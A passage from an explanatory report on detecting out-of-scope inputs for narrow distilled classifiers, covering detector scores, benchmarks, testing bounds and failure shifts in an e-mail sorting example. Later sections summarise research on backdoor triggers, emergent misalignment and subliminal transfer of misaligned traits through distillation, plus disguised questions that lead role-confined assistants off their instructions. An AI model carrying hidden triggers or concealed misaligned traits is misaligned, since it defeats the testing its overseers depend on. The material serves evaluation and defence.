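To make the sorter reject a message, the operator has to add a score with a threshold, or a category for everything else.

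### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector flags an input when the maximum softmax probability falls below a threshold, like the one the operator uses to defer likely mistakes within the task. This requires nothing extra, but it fails when a single feature makes the sorter confident. For example, the sorter may assign a 95% probability to "refund request" for a legal threat that mentions a refund.

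The energy score uses the logits before softmax:

energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

A high energy score here means that the input looks familiar, though some papers reverse the sign. Suppose a two-category classifier gives one message logits of 10 and 7, and another message logits of 3 and 0. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the first category gets a probability of 95% both times. The energy scores are 10.05 and 3.05. If familiar messages usually produce large logits, the energy score can flag the second message even though its softmax probability is the same as the first's.

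Distance detectors ignore the output and look at the model's features, usually those just before the final layer:

1. The operator runs the training e-mails through the model and records their features.
2. For each category, the operator averages the features to find a centre. The operator also measures how widely features spread around the centres in each direction.
3. When a new e-mail arrives, a program computes its distance from every centre.
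4. The program rejects the e-mail if even the nearest centre is too far away.

The usual measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h contains the e-mail's features, μ_c is the centre of category c, and the matrix Σ describes the spread. A gap counts for more in a direction where training e-mails hardly vary. If the standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 3 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, an e-mail three units from the centre scores 9 in the first direction and only 1 in the other. A nearest-neighbour detector does without centres and measures the distance to, say, the tenth-closest training e-mail.

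The operator can also collect messages that the sorter should reject and train it to assign them to a thirteenth category, "none of these". The sorter then learns directly from examples what to reject, but no collection can cover everything customers might send.

A small generative student can itself be the detector. *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (2022) distils a language model into a student on in-scope text, then rejects any input whose words are, on average, too improbable under the student.

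### Measuring a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-scope input scores higher than a random out-of-scope one. For example, if three in-scope e-mails score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two out-of-scope e-mails score 0.7 and 0.4, the in-scope e-mail scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

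AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one. The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of out-of-scope inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-scope inputs, so lower is better.

A detector with a respectable FPR95 can still create a lot of work by deferring in-scope inputs. Suppose 500 of 10,000 e-mails are out of scope and the FPR95 is 30%. The detector stops 350 of the 500 and lets 150 through. It also stops 475 of the 9,500 in-scope e-mails, so more than half of the messages in the deferral queue are there by mistake.

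### CLINC150 and the near miss

Before 2019, most public datasets for intent classification contained only queries that matched one of their labeled intents, so researchers couldn't use them to measure how well a model rejects other queries. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests to a digital assistant, covering 150 intents such as transferring money or updating a to-do list, and 1,200 requests that match none of them.

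Many of the out-of-scope requests closely resemble supported ones. For example, "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, but the assistant supports sending a text to mom. Such requests are hard even for people to write on demand. When Larson and colleagues gave crowd workers prompts meant to yield out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

The table gives results for BERT. Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system recognised as such.

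| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| "None" category, 100 examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| "None" category, 250 examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Softmax threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Separate in-or-out model first, 250 examples | 94.4 | 46.5 |

BERT chose the right intent out of 150 almost every time, but when trained with 100 out-of-scope examples labeled "none", it missed three in five out-of-scope requests. Adding 150 more of these examples raised its out-of-scope recall by 19 points and hardly changed its in-scope accuracy. The Rasa toolkit had the highest out-of-scope recall of any system, at 66.0%. Its in-scope accuracy was 90.9%, lower than BERT's, so a developer choosing by in-scope accuracy would have picked the weaker detector.

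These models are old, but the dataset is still used. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses it to test a detector built on features from MiniLM, one of the distilled models that did poorly on HANS.

### Detection before and after fine-tuning

A pretrained model can detect inputs on unrelated topics very well without any training on the task. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, measured distances in RoBERTa's features before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the FPR95, in percent, using Mahalanobis distance.

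| In scope | Out of scope | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion-group posts | CLINC150 requests | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News in some categories | News in other categories | 93.9 | 46.7 |

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa places all the text from one source in a single tight cluster, far from other kinds of text. Fine-tuning splits that cluster into separate ones for each category, and text from other sources tends to fall in the gaps between them. Detection worsened with more training. On another pair of datasets, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass through the data to 91.9% after ten.

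The result was the opposite for the news articles. They all come from the same source, so the pretrained model represents them similarly, and its detector accepted 94% of the articles it should have rejected. Fine-tuning on the in-scope categories halved that figure. Training on a task therefore seems to make a model better at detecting out-of-scope inputs that resemble the task's own, but worse at detecting inputs on unrelated topics.

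An unfamiliar input isn't always out of scope. The short film reviews, for example, are still positive or negative, and a sentiment classifier might well label them correctly. A detector that rejects all of them scores nearly perfectly by these measures, but it would send messages to the operator that the classifier could have handled.

Operators still need to fine-tune, because the pretrained features alone make a poor classifier. Uppaal and colleagues got 61% accuracy when they trained only the final layer, compared with 86% when they trained the whole network. A possible compromise is to run the original small model alongside the fine-tuned one, using the original to detect inputs on unrelated topics and the fine-tuned model to detect inputs that are close to the task but outside it. This roughly doubles the computation, which may be acceptable when the model is small. Either way, distance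 is the better score to start with, because it consistently beat softmax probability and energy on the fine-tuned models.

### General language models as detectors

An operator could instead describe the twelve categories to a large language model and ask whether a message fits any of them. *Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that ChatGPT and similar models did this well with few or no examples, but not as well as smaller models fine-tuned on a full training set. *Large Language Models Meet Open-World Intent Discovery and Recognition* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion about finding new intents among unfamiliar requests. Both papers tested models that are now several generations old, so the gap may have changed.

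Larger models also benefit more from extra reasoning. *ELOQ* (2024) tested whether models could recognise out-of-scope questions about news articles. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 10 points in models with 70 billion parameters, but in models with 3 to 8 billion the effect ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.7.

### Assistants confined by instructions

Many narrow services are general models restricted by written instructions. For example, a developer might instruct a model to answer questions about company holidays and refuse everything else. The model still has all its other abilities, so it stays within scope only if it follows those instructions.

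Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models 21 such roles. They tested each role with questions within it and with 3,351 factual questions outside it, on subjects such as mathematics. They also had a language model disguise the outside questions as requests that suited the role, without changing the underlying question. The table gives the English results for some of the models, in percent. The Qwen models ran without their reasoning mode.

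| Model | In-role accepted | Off-role refused | Disguised refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 87.5 | 99.0 | 46.0 |
| Qwen-3, 1.7 billion | 81.6 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The smallest models hardly kept to their roles. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen refused 18.5% of off-role questions, but it also refused 18.4% of the questions it was supposed to answer, so its refusals did not depend on the role. The pattern is less regular above that size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen refused more disguised questions than the 235-billion-parameter version, but it also refused more legitimate ones.

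Answering one disguised question made further answers more likely. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% after it had answered one in the same conversation.

Lei and colleagues tested a reminder, added after the user's message, to go back to the developer's instructions. Across all roles, it raised Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and lowered its acceptance of in-role questions by only about one percentage point. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder cut acceptance of in-role questions from 97% to 57%, so an operator would have to test it on each model.

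The disguised questions are unrelated to the assistant's task but deliberately worded to look relevant, so they aren't near misses in the sense of CLINC150. A holiday assistant is more likely to receive a straightforward question about sick pay, which this test doesn't include.

### Training a model to refuse

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to make the model itself reject requests outside its task. In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to do six kinds of task, including summarising and judging sentiment, and trained it to reject maths problems and simulated program runs. They then tested it on kinds of request it had not been trained to reject, such as general-knowledge questions and recipes.

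The study compared written instructions with several kinds of training. Fine-tuning trained the model to reply that it couldn't answer. A probe, a small separate network, classified each request as accepted or rejected based on the model's internal activity. Circuit Breakers, a method designed to stop dangerous answers, kept the internal activity for allowed requests close to the original. For rejected requests, it pushed the activity perpendicular to its original direction, which ruins the model's answer. The figures are percentages of requests rejected.

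| Method | Allowed | Disallowed, seen in training | Disallowed, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Probe | 19 | 100 | 91 |

Fine-tuning did worse than the instructions alone on kinds of request not used in training, although it looks best if the operator tests only the kinds that were. The model had apparently learned to recognise maths and program runs rather than everything outside its job, which is the weakness of any "none of these" category. When Yunis and colleagues swapped the two groups, so that the model trained on six kinds of rejected task instead of two, it rejected 52% of requests of new kinds. The swap changed the allowed tasks too, but fine-tuning also improved greatly in separate experiments that only added more kinds of rejected request.

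The probe rejected the most new requests, but it also rejected almost a fifth of the allowed ones. It worked poorly on smaller models, which is a drawback for using it on students. The other methods performed similarly across model sizes. They could also enforce finer limits, such as allowing summaries of news but not of other text, although fine-tuning again needed varied examples of what to reject.

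### Whether a student knows its limits better than its teacher

In the news article experiments, training on the task helped RoBERTa recognise inputs just outside it. This gives some support to the idea that a narrow student should detect unfamiliar inputs better than a broad teacher, because the student has learned only one task. But RoBERTa stayed the same size throughout and had no teacher. A proper test would compare a teacher, its student and a same-size control on the same unknown inputs.

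*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) reports such a test on a year of real internet traffic. The models had to identify which of 102 web services produced an encrypted connection. The teacher was an ensemble with 11.3 million weights, and the student had about 101,000. Abbasi held back 19 services as unknowns. Eight were "near" unknowns, from categories in which the models had learned other services, and eleven came from two categories the models had never seen. The table gives AUROC.

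| Model | Near, energy | Near, softmax | Far, energy | Far, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| Same-size control | 0.846 | 0.824 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Student, temperature 4 | 0.788 | 0.794 | 0.812 | 0.829 |

With the energy score, the small control detected near unknowns better than the teacher did, which fits the claim. With softmax probability, the teacher did better on both kinds of unknowns. The distilled student did worse than the control in every column, so distillation removed the small model's one advantage. A student distilled at a temperature of 1 scored within 0.002 of the control, probably because the teacher was so confident at that temperature that its targets nearly equalled the correct labels.

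When Abbasi measured distances in the models' features, the teacher's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the control's, an advantage that had not appeared in measurements based on logits or probabilities. The student distilled at a temperature of 4 had most of the same advantage, but a small model trained with label smoothing and no teacher gained even more. Abbasi added this analysis after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming on other data.

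None of these models detected unknown traffic well. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known traffic, the teacher also accepted 63% of the unknown traffic, and the control accepted 67%. The teacher's lead shrank slightly over the 35 weeks of testing, so its extra size did not make it more robust to changes in the traffic.

Older studies of image models disagree about how much of a teacher's detection ability a student inherits. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that students had about the same AUROC as their teachers, even when the two had different designs. A student also recognised certain outliers that its teacher had been trained to recognise. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reports that the effect of distillation depended on the model and the detection score. With a nearest-neighbour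 detector, a distilled ResNet-50 did much better than an ordinary one, while a distilled image transformer did worse.

The distillation method can greatly affect how well a student detects inputs outside its task. In *Trust the uncertain teacher*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled BERT into smaller models that sort banking requests into 77 intents, then tested whether the students could tell these requests from those in CLINC150. At the usual threshold, a student distilled with TinyBERT accepted 70% of the CLINC150 requests, while one distilled with the paper's own method accepted 24%.

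The method first trains the teacher to be less certain about hard examples, then partly corrects its mistakes. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.7 to a wrong intent and 0.2 to the right one, the student's target becomes 0.35 for the wrong intent and 0.55 for the right one, so the student still learns that the two are easy to confuse.

Higher accuracy on in-scope requests again didn't mean better detection of out-of-scope ones. Of the students trained with two other methods in the comparison, the one that was more accurate on banking requests (93.5% against 92.7%) accepted more of the CLINC150 requests (39% against 30%). Kim and colleagues don't report how well the teacher or an undistilled control detected these requests, so the results can't show whether any student did better than its teacher. CLINC150 also includes banking and credit-card requests. Unless the researchers removed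 them, some of the "out-of-scope" test requests were closely related to the banking task, or were even ones that a banking assistant ought to accept.

The evidence doesn't support the claim as a general rule. Whether a small model detects near misses better than a larger one can depend on the score used, and being narrow doesn't make it reliable at detecting unrelated topics. An operator who replaces a teacher with a student should therefore choose the detector and its threshold again, using both near misses from the service's own mail and messages on unrelated topics.

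## Whether a narrow model is easier to test

Suppose that in testing, the e-mail sorter has never sent a fraud report to the advertising team. How much this proves depends on the number of tests and where the test e-mails came from.

### What a clean test proves

If the sorter makes this mistake on a share p of e-mails, the chance that it makes none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After n tests without a mistake, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that the mistake rate is below 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 tests.

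The formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how broad its job is. A general assistant that passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from its own traffic gets the same 0.1% bound. But if 1% of its requests are about tax, only about 30 of the tests cover tax, and the bound for tax questions is about 10%. A narrow model has an advantage because all its tests cover the same job.

Even so, the sorter is tested on only a few e-mails of each kind. The earlier plan uses 20 test e-mails for each of 720 combinations. If the sorter passes all 14,400, that shows its average failure rate is below about 0.02%, but the rate for any single combination could still be as high as about 14%. The average also counts rare and common combinations equally, so the operator has to reweight it to match live traffic.

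The tests must also be independent. If an operator makes 3,000 tests by rewriting 300 e-mails ten times each, they may provide little more evidence than 300 tests, which give a bound of 1%. If a developer fixes the student after each failure and reruns the same tests, the student will eventually pass them all, but the bound no longer applies because the developer has fitted the student to those tests.

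The most important limit is that the bound covers only the distribution the tests came from. If a share q of live traffic comes from elsewhere, and nothing is known about the student's behaviour there, the overall bound is

(1 − q) × 3/n + q

With q = 2%, this is 2.1% after 3,000 tests and 2.0% after 30,000. Beyond a certain point, the operator gains more by reducing q, for example by enforcing an operational design domain, than by running more tests of the same kind.

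### Equal scores, different models

Two students can also pass the same tests but behave differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

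On HANS, where the shared-words shortcut fails half the time, the models' accuracy varied widely. It ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, on pairs that swap subject and object, and from 5% to 55% on all the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The 0% that BERT scored on swapped pairs in the original HANS study was therefore partly bad luck, but even the best of the 100 models did little better than guessing.

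McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small random differences decide which one it finds. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that fits this explanation. Models that use grammar and models that compare words lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of weights where the training error is low.

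D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the case where a shortcut improves the score on familiar data. In that case, one would expect every model trained the same way to learn the shortcut and fail in the same way. With underspecification, the good and bad solutions score equally well on familiar data, so the result can change with the random seed.

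They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds, and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times after pretraining on 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated photos | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Photos with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
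| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but varied far more on some of the altered photos. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do well on those photos, so choosing the copy with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have helped little. Average accuracy can also hide disagreement between copies. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet photos and 51% of ObjectNet photos.

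Calibration can vary in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. They compared two copies that were about equally well calibrated on images from the four types of camera used in training. On a fifth type, their calibration clearly differed. A hospital with only the first four types would have had no reason to prefer one copy to the other.

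Small models don't necessarily vary more between training runs than large ones. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.8 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.2 for BERT-large. Both were tested on familiar data, so the result doesn't show which model would vary more after a shift. None of these experiments used distilled students. Learning from the same teacher might make students more alike, but that needs testing.

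When the operator of the e-mail sorter retrains the student, the new version can match the old one on the usual test set but lack robustness that the old one had by chance. Stress tests, which probe a particular kind of shift, can reveal this if the operator runs them on every version. A small student has an advantage because its developer is more likely to have the compute to train 20 copies and keep the one that does best on the stress tests. This protects only against the shifts that those tests cover.

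### Estimating accuracy without labels

Disagreement between copies can also be useful, because measuring it requires no correct answers. Earlier work found that models' accuracy on shifted data often has a linear relationship with their accuracy on familiar data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that where this relationship holds, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree usually follows nearly the same line. An operator can therefore estimate the line from agreement on unlabelled e-mails and use it to predict accuracy.

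The simpler version of their method has three steps:

1. The operator measures how often each pair of models agrees on familiar e-mails and on the new ones.
2. The operator converts these rates with Φ⁻¹, the transformation used earlier for accuracy on the line, and fits a straight line through the pairs.
3. The operator puts a model's known accuracy on familiar e-mails into the same line to predict its accuracy on the new ones.

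Suppose one pair of students agrees on 90% of familiar e-mails and 80% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 67%, respectively. After the probit transformation, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.33. For a student with 85% accuracy on familiar e-mails, the line predicts about 73% accuracy on new ones.

A more elaborate version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. On eight shifts where the line held, its average error in predicting accuracy ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On the two where the line didn't hold, tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photos from new cameras, the average error was about 5 points. The operator can often recognise such cases without labels, because the agreement rates don't form a line either. The method can use versions saved during a single training run instead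 of many separately trained models, and these gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two shifts.

This makes narrow students easier to monitor, since training and comparing them takes little compute. But Baek and colleagues don't claim that their finding is universal, and it could fail badly for students that share a shortcut. If every student sorts by product name, they will agree on nearly every e-mail even after the name stops predicting the label. Large models share mistakes too. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Checking agreement also can't identify out-of-scope messages, because all the students might put a legal threat in the same wrong category.

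### Where large models fail

A large general model would be easier to trust if it made mistakes only on hard requests. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this was true of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and transformations of text, such as putting a list of drugs in order. The researchers also estimated how difficult people expect each question to be.

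Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. All the models did worse on questions that people expect to be harder, so human judgement of difficulty is some guide to where they fail. But the improvements came mostly on hard questions, and mistakes on easy ones persisted. GPT-4, for example, improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. In one example, a model that can add 50-digit numbers fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92".

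The newer models also declined to answer less often. They gave plausible wrong answers where an early model might have produced text that was obviously not an answer. Human checking didn't make up for this, because participants accepted too many wrong answers at nearly every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

The paper's title is harsher than its results, since the later models were right more often and less sensitive to the wording of a question. However, a larger share of their failures were wrong answers. The newest models date from 2023, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or extended reasoning, so the error rates don't describe current systems. The finding is still a reason for operators not to assume that a model is safe on easy requests because it handles hard ones.

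This only weakly supports using a narrow student. The study did not include any narrow students, and a student that relies on a shortcut will also fail on e-mails that people find easy.

A classifier does have the advantage that, with fixed weights, it should give the same label every time it receives the same e-mail. Many language models generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary. *Beyond accuracy* reports three runs each of twelve language models on an assessment task in medical education. Several completed one run without errors and failed another completely. An operator who tests a generative model only once could therefore miss a fault that appears on the next run.

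### Narrow training with broad effects

The case for dense testing assumes that a developer who trains a model on one task knows which behaviour to test. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an exception. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model judged 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers to eight such questions to be misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1.

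The harm seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Other researchers have since produced misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and solutions that cheat. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a possible explanation, the finding that models learn a broad change of persona more easily than a narrow one.

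A developer could miss this by testing only the trained task. The effect was also stronger when a question's format resembled the training examples. Betley and colleagues could also train a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request, so no number of tests without that word would reveal the misbehavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment was uneven across questions, so a short list of questions can mislead. However, they could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning.

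The results are less worrying for small students. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in weaker models, and another group tested models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that misalignment usually increased with size. The training data were also mostly artificial and entirely narrow, and *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites an objection that real training data rarely are. Mixing in harmless examples reduces the effect. In one study, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure.

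Most importantly, an e-mail classifier cannot express such views because its possible outputs are fixed. A generative student that writes replies to customers could express them, even if its developer trained it only on refunds.

Distillation can also introduce unwanted behaviour. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't purely numerical and trained a copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, an effect they call subliminal learning.

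Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The teacher was GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. Its students gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time after training on numbers it generated, and about 8% of the time after training on its solutions to school maths problems. Students of ordinary teachers stayed below 1%. The researchers had kept only maths solutions with correct answers and no visible sign of misalignment, so a developer who inspected them would have found nothing wrong.

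The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model, or from very similar ones. A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theorem shows why. Suppose the two start with the same weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount Δ. Let G contain the derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever inputs the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about GΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction GᵀGΔ, and

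Δ · (GᵀGΔ) = ‖GΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. This argument holds only if both models start from the same weights. A large teacher and a small student normally start from different weights, which should protect most task-specific students.

Later papers disagree about how far this protection goes. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a study in which traits passed between models of different designs when the teacher wrote ordinary language instead of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning shortcut that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*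 (2026) adds that students often acquire traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait can miss the change. A developer who distils a model into a copy of itself or a closely related model should therefore test the student's general behaviour as well as its performance on the task.

### An example with 100,000 requests

The e-mail service shows more simply how failures can shift from one kind to another. In an invented example, it receives 100,000 requests, of which 2% are out of scope. The student gets 5% of in-scope requests wrong and mislabels every out-of-scope request. The operator can put a gate in front of the student to detect and defer out-of-scope requests. The gate wrongly rejects 5% of in-scope requests and catches 80% of out-of-scope ones. The large teacher answers every request in its own words and gets 6% of in-scope requests and 30% of out-of-scope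 ones wrong.

The table gives the number of undetected errors, first with 2% of requests out of scope and then with 6%. In the last row, the teacher answers the requests that the gate defers, with the same error rates as before.

| Arrangement | Errors at 2% | Deferred at 2% | Errors at 6% | Deferred at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 6,900 | 0 | 10,700 | 0 |
| Student with gate | 5,055 | 6,500 | 5,665 | 9,500 |
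| Teacher alone | 6,480 | 0 | 7,440 | 0 |
| Student with gate, then teacher | 5,829 | 6,500 | 7,387 | 9,500 |

The student is more accurate than the teacher on in-scope requests, and a test on those requests would correctly show this in both periods. Without the gate, the student makes more errors overall because it is far more likely than the teacher to get an out-of-scope request wrong. It would make fewer errors than the teacher only if less than about 1.4% of requests were out of scope. When the out-of-scope share rises from 2% to 6%, the student makes 3,800 more errors and the teacher 960 more.

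With the gate, the student's errors rise by only 610, but most of the difference is now in the deferral queue. At 2%, the queue contains 6,500 requests, of which 4,900 are in scope, and the student would have answered 4,655 of those correctly. All 6,500 still need handling. If people handle them without mistakes, the arrangement comfortably outperforms the teacher. If the teacher handles them, the advantage at 6% shrinks to 53 errors in 100,000 requests, although the student still saves computation on the other 90,500.

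How many out-of-scope requests the gate must catch depends on who handles the requests it defers. If people handle them perfectly, the gate has to catch only about 9% of out-of-scope requests to match the teacher at 2%, and about 50% at 6%. If the teacher handles them, the gate has to catch about 34% and 79%. The 80% in the example barely meets that last requirement, and real detectors can do much worse, as in Abbasi's tests on internet traffic.

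The gate may also get worse when the traffic changes. Suppose the additional out-of-scope requests closely resemble supported ones, and the gate's catch rate falls from 80% to 35% as out-of-scope requests rise to 6% of traffic. The student then makes 8,365 undetected errors, more than the teacher's 7,440, even if people handle every deferred request perfectly. The number of deferred requests rises only from 6,500 to 6,800, so the operator gets little warning. If the gate still caught 80%, it would defer 9,500 requests, an increase that would be much easier to notice.

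These figures also assume that the student still gets only 5% of in-scope requests wrong. If a shortcut it relies on stops working and that error rate doubles to 10%, a gate that still catches 80% of out-of-scope requests leaves 10,130 undetected errors when 6% of requests are out of scope. The gate looks for out-of-scope requests, so it can't be expected to stop in-scope requests that the student now gets wrong.

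The operator therefore has to test the gate as well as the student, and the gate is harder to test. A random sample of 1,000 live requests would contain only about 20 that are out of scope. If the gate caught 16 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Narrowing that range to about 7 percentage points would take 500 out-of-scope requests. To find that many, the operator would have to label about 25,000 live requests, compared with 14,400 for the dense test of the sorter. Writing artificial examples would take less work, but the result would apply to the requests the operator had thought of, which may differ from the ones customers send.
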